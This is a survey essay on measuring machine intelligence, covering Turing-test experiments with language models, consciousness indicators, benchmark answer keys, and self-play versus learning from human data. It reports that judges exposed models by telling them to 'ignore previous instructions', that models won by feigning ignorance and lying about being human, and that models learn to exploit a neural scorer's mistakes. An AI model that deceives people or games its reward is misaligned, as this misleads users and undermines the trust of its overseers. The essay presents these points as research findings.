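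*Turing cycles (2026)*, a blog post, points out that Chen and his co-authors use "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably. Some definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, set a different standard, so someone could accept that a model has broad and deep abilities and still deny that it is AGI.

### Performance and competence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers need to find out how machines reach their answers as well as how many they get right. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes adapting methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also cannot explain what they are thinking. How a machine reaches its answers affects how far people can trust it and how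 closely they need to supervise it.

One of her warnings is the case of Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans under different conditions and found that he did badly when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people made small, unintentional movements, so his correct answers were not evidence that he could do arithmetic.

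Psychologists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, its underlying ability. Hans performed well without the competence, but an animal can also have a competence and perform badly. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights might wrongly conclude that rats could not learn them.

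Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a difference in performance shows a difference in competence only if the test places similar limits on both sides. For example, engineers can alter a photograph so that a vision program misidentifies it while people see nothing wrong. This mistake does not prove that the program never recognised objects, because it may detect faint patterns that human eyes cannot pick up. People have also made some of the same mistakes when researchers showed them altered pictures for only a fraction of a second. A fair comparison might blur the program's input to match human vision, or give people as little time as the program effectively has.

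The way a researcher asks a question can also hide a language model's competence. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) tested whether models knew which of two sentences was grammatical, both by asking them and by checking which sentence they assigned a higher probability. The probabilities generally revealed more knowledge than the answers did. The standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 similarly hid some of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

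Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two errors that come from taking people as the standard. The first is to assume that a model failed because it lacked an ability, when the cause was incidental, such as the wording or a limit on the length of its answer. The second, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to accept that a model performs well but deny that it has the competence, merely because its method differs from the human one.

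A machine can do arithmetic by a method that is genuine but strange to people. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like a clock with 113 hours. A person would add the numbers and then subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead represented the numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometry. This method is correct, and it worked for pairs of numbers that the network had not seen in training, so it would be unreasonable to say that the network could not add.

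Clever Hans also used an unusual method, so an unusual method alone does not show whether a system is intelligent. Hans's method depended on something unrelated to arithmetic and failed when the experimenter removed it, while the network's method followed the structure of the problem. Researchers can look for this difference by changing irrelevant details, trying new cases and, where possible, examining the process itself. These checks apply Block's point in practice. His complete table would pass every behavioural test, but no real system has a complete table, and a system that relied on a partial table would fail on cases outside it.

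Mitchell and her colleagues used this approach in 2025 with simple puzzles in the style of ARC. They asked models for both the answer to each puzzle and the rule behind it. With puzzles given as text, some models got about as many right as people did, but their stated rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. With puzzles given as images, the models scored much lower, although many of their stated rules captured the intended idea. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore have overrated the models on text and underrated them on images. A stated rule is only indirect evidence, since a model may describe a rule it did not use. The models tested were also older than those that later mastered ARC-AGI-3, so the results show the method's usefulness more than current models' abilities.

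### Consciousness and moral status

A competent system may have no experiences. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and sentient if it can have good or bad feelings, such as pleasure or pain. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Behavioural definitions of intelligence cover none of these properties. For instance, an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework can collect a high reward whether or not it enjoys anything.

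A being can also have moral status without much intelligence. A mouse is much worse at mathematics than a modern language model, but most people think it is wrong to hurt a mouse for fun, because it can probably suffer. On the common view that moral status depends on sentience, a machine's score on an intelligence test does not by itself determine whether it has a claim to protection.

Behaviour is nevertheless the usual evidence that others have feelings. In *Alan Turing, moralist*, Aaronson reads Turing's paper as a moral plea to judge others by their relevant behaviour and not by an "inner essence" that nobody can observe. People have often denied that outsiders had minds or feelings like their own, and judging by behaviour would protect against that mistake. But it works well for people partly because they are so similar in other ways. When someone cries out after touching a hot stove,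 observers can reasonably assume that the cry has the same cause as their own would.

Research on animals relies on similar reasoning. In experiments by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, hermit crabs that received small electric shocks were more likely to leave a less preferred type of shell than a preferred one. This suggests that the crabs weighed the shock against the value of the shell rather than reacting by simple reflex. It is some evidence of pain, and it is stronger because crabs have not learned from human descriptions of pain and have no reason to imitate people who feel it.

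Language models lack that advantage because they are trained on human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. They learn what people say when they are afraid, hurt or lonely, and can reproduce those signs whether or not they feel anything, even if nobody intended a deception. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. Companies may also have commercial reasons to make their products seem warm and alive. A sign is good evidence of feeling only if it is much more likely to appear when the feeling is present. If training on human text would produce the sign either way, observing it should change our beliefs very little.

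More elaborate behaviour does not easily avoid the problem. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) had language models play a game for points and told them that some choices carried a penalty of pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was intense enough. This resembles the crabs' behaviour, but the models were trained on many stories in which people accept a loss to avoid pain. Keeling and his colleagues did not treat the result as proof of sentience.

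The gaming problem weakens the evidence both for and against feelings in language models, rather than showing that they have none. A developer can also train a model to deny having feelings, and that denial would be as uninformative as a claim to have them.

Many researchers therefore look for evidence inside the system. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, most of which were first developed to explain human consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when it enters a limited workspace that makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once. Investigators can check for such a workspace by studying an AI system's design, without asking the system how it feels. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong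 candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that met these indicators.

Internal indicators are harder to produce by imitation, because learning to write about loneliness does not automatically give a system a global workspace, but they have other weaknesses. The theories disagree, so a system might satisfy one and fail another. Scientists tested the theories mainly by comparing brain activity with what people said they experienced, so the human case is again the standard. The report also assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle would deny. Finally, engineers might build a workspace because it improves performance, and the indicator could then be met by a very simple device that few people would think conscious.

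Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a behavioural test that removes the opportunity to imitate. Developers would prevent an AI system from learning what people have written about consciousness, then see whether it came up with such ideas itself, for instance by wondering whether it could survive without its body. A positive result would be much harder to explain as copying. The test is difficult to apply to language models because feelings appear in almost everything people write, from novels to product reviews, and removing every trace of them would leave very little to train on.

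## What tests against humans have measured

For decades no machine won the imitation game, so people could only argue about what a win would mean. Now that language models have begun to win, researchers can use thousands of verdicts to check what judges pay attention to and which abilities a machine needs to pass as human.

### The imitation game with language models

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had people play the game online. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. Both tried to convince the judge that they were the human. After five minutes at most, the judge decided which one was human and gave reasons. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played four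 rounds as judge and four as witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

In some earlier studies, the judge talked to a single witness and decided whether it was human. GPT-4o passed as human 77 per cent of the time in this format. The three-party game is probably harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

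Jones and Bergen gave the language models two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied recent news and facts the other players would know, such as how much the study paid. The longer version added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine, rather than the person, as the human.

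| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Turing predicted that machines would deceive the judge at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 reached 30 per cent even without the persona. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within seven points of that, so 30 per cent is a low standard.

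Jones and Bergen first posted these results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The version published in May 2026 adds a study with fifteen-minute conversations, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, so both passed. ELIZA won 17 per cent. Among Prolific participants, the win rates of LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA were each about ten percentage points lower than in the short games. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they are weak evidence that extra time helps judges a little.

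### Why the experiment included ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA often replies by rephrasing the user's words. If someone types "I am worried about my exam", it might reply "How long have you been worried about your exam?", even though it has no information about exams or worry.

Jones and Bergen used the chatbot ELIZA to check that their judges were paying attention. Hayes and Ford had objected that a machine wins the imitation game when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, which can also happen because the judge is careless. Judges who guessed at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time. The actual judges picked it much less often, so they could tell at least some machines from people.

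This answers only part of the objection, because judges who can detect large differences between a model and a human may still miss small ones. Whether a model passes also depends on the number of games. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges do not pick the human significantly more often than chance. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without the persona passed despite winning only 42 per cent of its games, because it played only 76. The same win rate in four times as many games would have been strong evidence that judges could identify it.

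GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids this problem because it won significantly more than half its games. Its success raises another difficulty, though, since judges who choose the machine 73 per cent of the time are responding to a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, so a machine can beat a real person by fitting that idea better. They add that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

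### Persona, style and feigned ignorance

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, and in half of them they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation, though some just had a feeling.

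These methods were not especially effective. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate.

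Judges were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something that any AI should know. A language model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to seem human, just as Turing's imagined machine had to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. This supports Hayes and Ford's complaint that the game rewards deception. Jones accepts the point and calls the test "a game about lying for the models", as quoted in Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

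The persona prompt, a paragraph about slang, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving the model any new ability to reason, so the win rate is a poor measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona does not invalidate the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train a model to behave this way without them. This is a good answer to the charge of cheating.

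The results for GPT-4o are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain chemistry, but judges judged it to be the human about as often as they did ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, since a winning machine must seem more human than about half the real people it faces. They are right that a persona would be little use to a program that could not follow a conversation, but all the language models in the study could follow one, so differences in style had a large effect on which of them won. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures human-likeness rather than intelligence. In 1950 a lack of intelligence would have been the easiest way to spot a machine, but machines are now so good at mathematics and chess that judges look for other signs.

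### Six tasks in language and vision

A machine can also pass as human outside conversation. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten machine judges. In most tests, the judge saw one answer or a finished conversation and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, has the same totals and includes results for each task.

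Zhang and colleagues summarise the verdicts with this score:

detectability = (share of human answers labelled human + share of machine answers labelled machine) / 2

Human judges correctly labelled 67 per cent of the picture captions written by humans and 46 per cent of those written by machines, so they mistook 54 per cent of the machine captions for human ones. The average of the two rates is 56.5 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that judges would average by guessing.

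| Task | Answer | Human judges (%) | Machine judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | A description of a picture | 57 | 78 |
| Word association | The word that another word brings to mind | 53 | Better than people |
| Conversation | Up to 12 messages from each side | 57 | 66 |
| Colour estimation | The main colour in a picture | 58 | Worse than people |
| Object detection | Three words for what is in a picture | 58 | 81 |
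| Attention prediction | The path of the eyes across a picture | 57 | 80 |

A score near 50 can mean that the machine is a good imitator or that the judge does not know what to look for. With eye movements, the judges' lack of knowledge was clearly part of the explanation, since they did no better than chance when Zhang and colleagues laid eye movements over the wrong pictures. They noticed only obvious oddities, such as eyes that never left a single point.

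Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version of the conversation task, in which a judge questioned a person and a machine and decided which was which. The machine was GPT-3.5, which had been among the better imitators in the finished conversations. But judges identified it every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave itself away by saying that it was an AI program and could not answer. It also answered advanced science questions with suspicious ease.

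In a further study, Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off. Judges were no longer always right, but they did better in longer conversations. The live results suggest that judges do much better when they choose their own questions, although GPT-3.5's refusals made the task easier than it would be with a model prepared for the game.

### Machine judges

Most of the machine judges were simple classifiers. A language model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and the classifier was trained on labelled examples to use those numbers to separate human answers from machine answers. For conversations, the classifier was given only one sentence at a time, while human judges could read the whole exchange.

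The classifiers' success shows that an answer can seem human to people without closely resembling what people produce. Blenderbot, an older conversation program, was the hardest for human judges to detect but the easiest for the classifier, because its sentences had regularities that a program could find. In conversations between two AI systems, people labelled Blenderbot human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they correctly identified humans who were talking to each other.

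The comparison was slightly unfair, because the classifiers had trained on thousands of labelled answers and the human judges had not. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some people a short training session and retrained the classifiers on the same small number of examples. People then did better than the classifiers at captions and colours, worse at word association, objects and eye movements, and about equally well at conversation. The classifiers also did worse on AI systems they had not seen in training, and fell slightly behind people at conversation.

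General chatbots can be much weaker judges. In a study reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT also judged conversations poorly without an example, but improved after seeing one with the correct labels. It seems that machines can often detect other machines when shown what to look for, but have no general talent for it.

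### Human-likeness and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report that models' ability to pass as human had almost no correlation with their standard performance scores. They compared the two for image captioning, which has established ways of grading answers. The captioning model GIT had a better standard score than BLIP, but BLIP imitated humans better. Other pairs of models were about equally hard to tell from humans but had different standard scores.

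If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a program that makes the same mistake imitates them well but gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also describe a GPT-4 caption that was accurate but missed part of what people found striking about the picture.

The evidence is limited to one task and a small number of models. The standard scores also partly measure human-likeness, since they compare a machine's caption with captions people wrote. In object detection, the most human-like system, Detectron, also had very high accuracy. The results show that accuracy and human-likeness can differ, but not that they are unrelated in general.

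Both sides of the dispute can use this finding. Critics of human-like AI can argue that developers who want a capable machine should not spend effort making it pass for a person. Supporters can reply that if better performance does not automatically make a system more human-like, anyone who wants a machine that people find easy to predict will have to measure human-likeness separately. But passing as human in a single answer is weak evidence that people could predict the system's behaviour, because predictability also depends on how the system acts in new situations.

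### When people disagree with the official answers

Many tests compare machines with people indirectly, by marking a machine's answers against a key that is supposed to represent human judgement. Ying and colleagues checked the keys of nine such benchmarks, using 30 questions from each, on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, who rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of choosing one, and then rated their confidence.

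On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88 per cent, for simple ethical questions. For a test of whether remarks are supportive, it was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

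A model that scored 95 per cent on one of these tests would match the answer key better than most people do. It would therefore not be answering as people do, though a developer might call its performance superhuman. On the supportive remarks, a model would have to disagree with the key about half the time to resemble the participants.

The answer keys also don't show how people disagree. Many participants confidently chose a rating in the middle of the scale, but on some questions about irony, ratings clustered at the two ends. If half the participants rate a remark 0 and half rate it 100, a model that always answers 50 has the right average but matches no one's rating. One measure that Ying and colleagues suggest would reveal this, because it depends on how far the model's ratings would have to move to match the human ones. In this example, each rating would have to move 50 points.

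Ying and colleagues chose subjective tasks, so the figure of 69.7 per cent does not apply to tests of mathematics or programming. They used 30 questions from each benchmark, so the results for individual tests are approximate. Still, the findings are good evidence that a high score on a test of social or moral judgement does not show that a machine thinks, or even answers, like a person.

A language model may also pass a familiar psychological test only because it remembers the answer. Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to find out when children begin to understand that other people can have false beliefs. A child hears that Sally put a marble in a basket and that Anne moved it to a box while Sally was away, and then has to say where Sally will look for it. A language model has probably read both the test and its answer many times. Ying and colleagues add that many AI benchmarks rely mainly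 or entirely on this test, although a review of research on understanding other minds found 220 different tasks and measures.

### Whether to retire the Turing test

On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society held a meeting in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the experts there agreed to retire the test as an unhelpful distraction. Ball describes their judgement as "fairly unanimous" in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*

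Their main argument was that people are too easy to deceive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who hosted the meeting, said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled that people's reactions to ELIZA had shocked Weizenbaum, and suggested that papers like Turing's should have a half-life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that language models arguably pass the test, but called them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit this weakness in their users.

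Jones and Bergen's results make this argument less convincing for the three-party game. The people who confided in ELIZA were not trying to expose it. When judges knew that one witness was a machine and could compare it with a person, they rejected ELIZA 77 per cent of the time. The evidence better fits the view of Sarah Dillon of the University of Cambridge, who said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. She also counted seven imitation games in Turing's paper, which makes it hard to treat any one as the official test.

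Jones and Bergen defend the imitation game as an addition to other tests. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions on narrow subjects, so a model may do well because it has memorised similar questions or found a shortcut. In the game, which they call "inherently flexible, interactive, and adversarial", the judge can ask about anything and follow up a weak answer. The live experiment with GPT-3.5 supports their argument, since judges who asked their own questions detected a model that had often passed when judges only read finished conversations.

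Participants at a separate anniversary conference, at King's College, Cambridge, looked for replacements for the Turing test. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports their view that the test is not dead but has become "a limiting metaphor". They wanted several tests that together would examine how a system learns, how it reaches its answers and how it affects people. For instance, researchers could compare the pattern of a system's errors and response times with that of humans, which would give better evidence of how the system works than a judge's impression. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a later article in *Science* that also rejects framing the question about AI in terms of imitating, matching or replacing people.

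The free questioning that Jones and Bergen value does not depend on imitation. An examiner could press a machine on its mistakes and set it new problems without asking it to pretend to be a person. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive in a more limited way, and an agent gains nothing there by hiding what it knows. Without imitation, the examination would lose the direct comparison with a human witness, but it would no longer penalise a machine for knowing too much.

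## Whether learning from humans raises or limits machine ability

A machine that passes for a person has learned to produce what people produce, but it might have become more capable by learning another way. Researchers were first able to test this properly in board games, because a program can practise them without people and the score shows how well it plays.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 its developers introduced AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the first stage, starting with random moves and learning only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that even good data may limit the performance of a system that learns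 to copy it.

For any position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gives each possible move a probability, p, and estimates who will win, v. The program then uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated lines of play, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's preferences, π, and its estimate closer to the actual result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out some detail, it minimises

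(z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub>

where the sum covers every possible move a. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on a database of expert games to find out what human games would have contributed. They used nearly the same formula, but π now put all its weight on the move the expert had played, whereas for AlphaGo Zero it came from the program's own search. If the network gave the expert's move a probability of 0.2, the second term would be about 1.6. Raising the probability to 0.6 would cut the term to about 0.5, so the network learned to agree with the experts.

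The human-trained network picked the expert's move 60.4 per cent of the time, more often than AlphaGo Zero did. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) adds that after about 15 hours AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win a human game.

After three days AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and won by 100 games to 0. This famous result is weaker evidence about human data than the comparison between the two networks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues estimated that two changes to the design were worth about 600 Elo points each. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.)

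A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and had some hand-designed features, so the human contribution did not help it in the long run. Yet Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human examples had not confined it to human level. This suggests that the limit applies to systems that only copy humans.

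AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules and the scoring system, and built the grid and symmetries of the board into the program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports Gary Marcus's objection that it was therefore not a blank slate, and that it could not play variations of the game without further training. The rules were especially valuable because they let the program play millions of games and determine with certainty who had won each one. With the same advantage, the program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reached about AlphaGo's level without human games on modest hardware, using seven graphics processors for five months.

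### Chess programs that play like people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted a chess program that would make the same moves as a person of a given strength, including the mistakes. They adapted the network of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess. They made nine versions of the program, called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of ratings.

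Chess sites usually create opponents for weaker players by limiting how far ahead a strong program looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this weakens the program without making its play more human. Limited versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41 per cent of the time, and the strongest version was generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Leela, an open-source program that learns from self-play, matched at most 46 per cent of moves. The versions of Maia, each trained on games by humans of a particular level, matched between 46 and 53 per cent, and each did best with players close to its training level. They also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

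AlphaZero's strength depends on searching ahead, but adding a small search to Maia made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Developers can therefore aim for strength or human likeness separately, and a method that improves one may damage the other. Zhang and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between a model's ability to pass as human and its standard performance scores.

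The two aims can still share technology. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one network design for both. Trained on human games, it became Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves. Trained on games Leela played against itself, it raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". Their evidence supports this for network design, but they needed different training data to produce a humanlike player and a very strong one.

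### Why general systems began with human text

Maia copies human chess moves but, as *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out, does not explicitly model the thinking that leads people to them. Large language models copy human output on a much larger scale during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict human text. They may develop some human-like ways of representing the world, but pretraining rewards only accurate prediction.

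The most capable general systems all began by learning from human data, which is a serious difficulty for the view that learning from people mainly holds machines back. Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go and chess, but none that could also summarise a contract or discuss a medical symptom. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), although Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They say that agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems, and that human data supplied the missing breadth.

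A program can play Go against itself because the rules determine what each move leads to. Nobody can write such rules for calming an angry customer, but human text contains many descriptions of people trying. Pretraining on this text gives a model some competence at such tasks before anyone has worked out how to score them.

Imitation can produce a system that is better than the people it imitates. Suppose three chess players each choose the better of two moves 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A program that chose the move most of them preferred would be right 64.8 per cent of the time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data, provided it consistently chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability. The gain depends on people making different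 mistakes, because a majority vote preserves any misconception they all share.

### Learning beyond the examples

Developers can go further by using reinforcement learning after pretraining. They reward solutions that work, whether or not they match a person's, so the model can become more likely to use a method that no person wrote down.

Developers often teach a pretrained model to reason by having it copy worked solutions that people have written or selected. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained without this step. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that copying human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored and prevent it from discovering better, less human-like ones.

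R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each training question. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the model had set out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, was

A = (reward − average reward for the 16 answers) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and the format makes no difference. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write answers similar to the correct ones.

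R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, well above the average human competitor's score. It began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point it started using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

R1-Zero did not need people to supply worked reasoning, and ARC Prize concluded that it "removes the human bottleneck", but the model still depended on human text. If all 16 of its answers to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A network that typed random characters would almost never produce a correct solution to reinforce. R1-Zero could begin to learn because pretraining had already taught it enough mathematics to succeed occasionally. It also got the language it reasons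 in from human text, and the "wait" in its reasoning is what a person might write.

Reinforcement learning may also have made R1-Zero more reliable at tasks its pretrained version could sometimes do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared several pretrained models with versions given this kind of training. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when both had a very large number of attempts. This is good evidence that training with rewards does not automatically give a model new abilities, although it does not show that longer or more varied training could never do so.

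Training without human examples also had drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, and later trained it on other kinds of writing. Nature Asia reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the mathematics test, slightly more than R1-Zero. The examples therefore did no obvious harm, but R1's training differed in too many ways to conclude that they caused the improvement. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. In its tests, this made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse.

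### Silver and Sutton's argument for experience

Silver and Sutton argue that AI is leaving an "era of human data" and entering one in which agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They believe that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can improve a strong system. They add that existing human data cannot contain theorems or technologies that people have yet to discover.

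Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of treating each conversation separately, and to act through computers and instruments as well as through dialogue. They also expect agents to be rewarded according to the consequences of their actions, and to develop ways of reasoning that differ from human ones. They suggest that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its beliefs against the world to do better.

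Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards applies even to systems that never copy a human answer. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. They call this "prejudgement", because the person rates an action before seeing its effects. An expert might reject an odd-looking cake recipe that people would have loved. If the reward came from people who had eaten the cake, the agent could learn that the expert was wrong. Silver and Sutton conclude that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

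People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. A mathematician, for example, may be able to check a proof after failing for years to find one. Human judgement therefore sets a higher limit on machine ability than human examples do, but it is still a limit wherever judges cannot tell which answer is better. Replacing human judges with a neural network can create another problem. DeepSeek avoided using one to score R1-Zero's reasoning because, in its experience, models learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

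Silver and Sutton also leave a large role for people. A user might ask for help with fitness, and a reward function would combine measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep. If those measurements turned out to be poor ones, the system would change them based on the user's satisfaction. People would still decide what counts as success, but they would no longer have to show the agent how to achieve it.

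AlphaProof, one of the main examples in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", also began with human work. It reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after starting with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generating about 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checked each step. The human proofs made up roughly a thousandth of the total, but they may have contributed more than that to its ability, since it might not have been able to start without them.

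Silver has since founded a company to test the more radical position. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors, that the company aims to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from experience, with no pretraining. If such a system became as broadly capable as a language model, it would show that human text was a convenient but unnecessary starting point.

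### The mathematical results of 2026

Systems that began with human text have already proved mathematical results that people had not. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

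A result from November is even harder to explain as the repetition of human opinion. It concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two very large square tables of numbers, called matrices. The obvious method for tables with n rows takes about n<sup>3</sup> operations, and decades of human work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25. The model found a faster method than any person had, and ruled out the exponent of 2 that many researchers expected.

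These proofs show that a system built on human text can exceed people. They are still compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation alone is unlikely to be enough, because mathematics suits training by reward unusually well. The proofs don't show how much of the achievement came from human text and how much from later training, because no equally capable system has been trained without human text for comparison.

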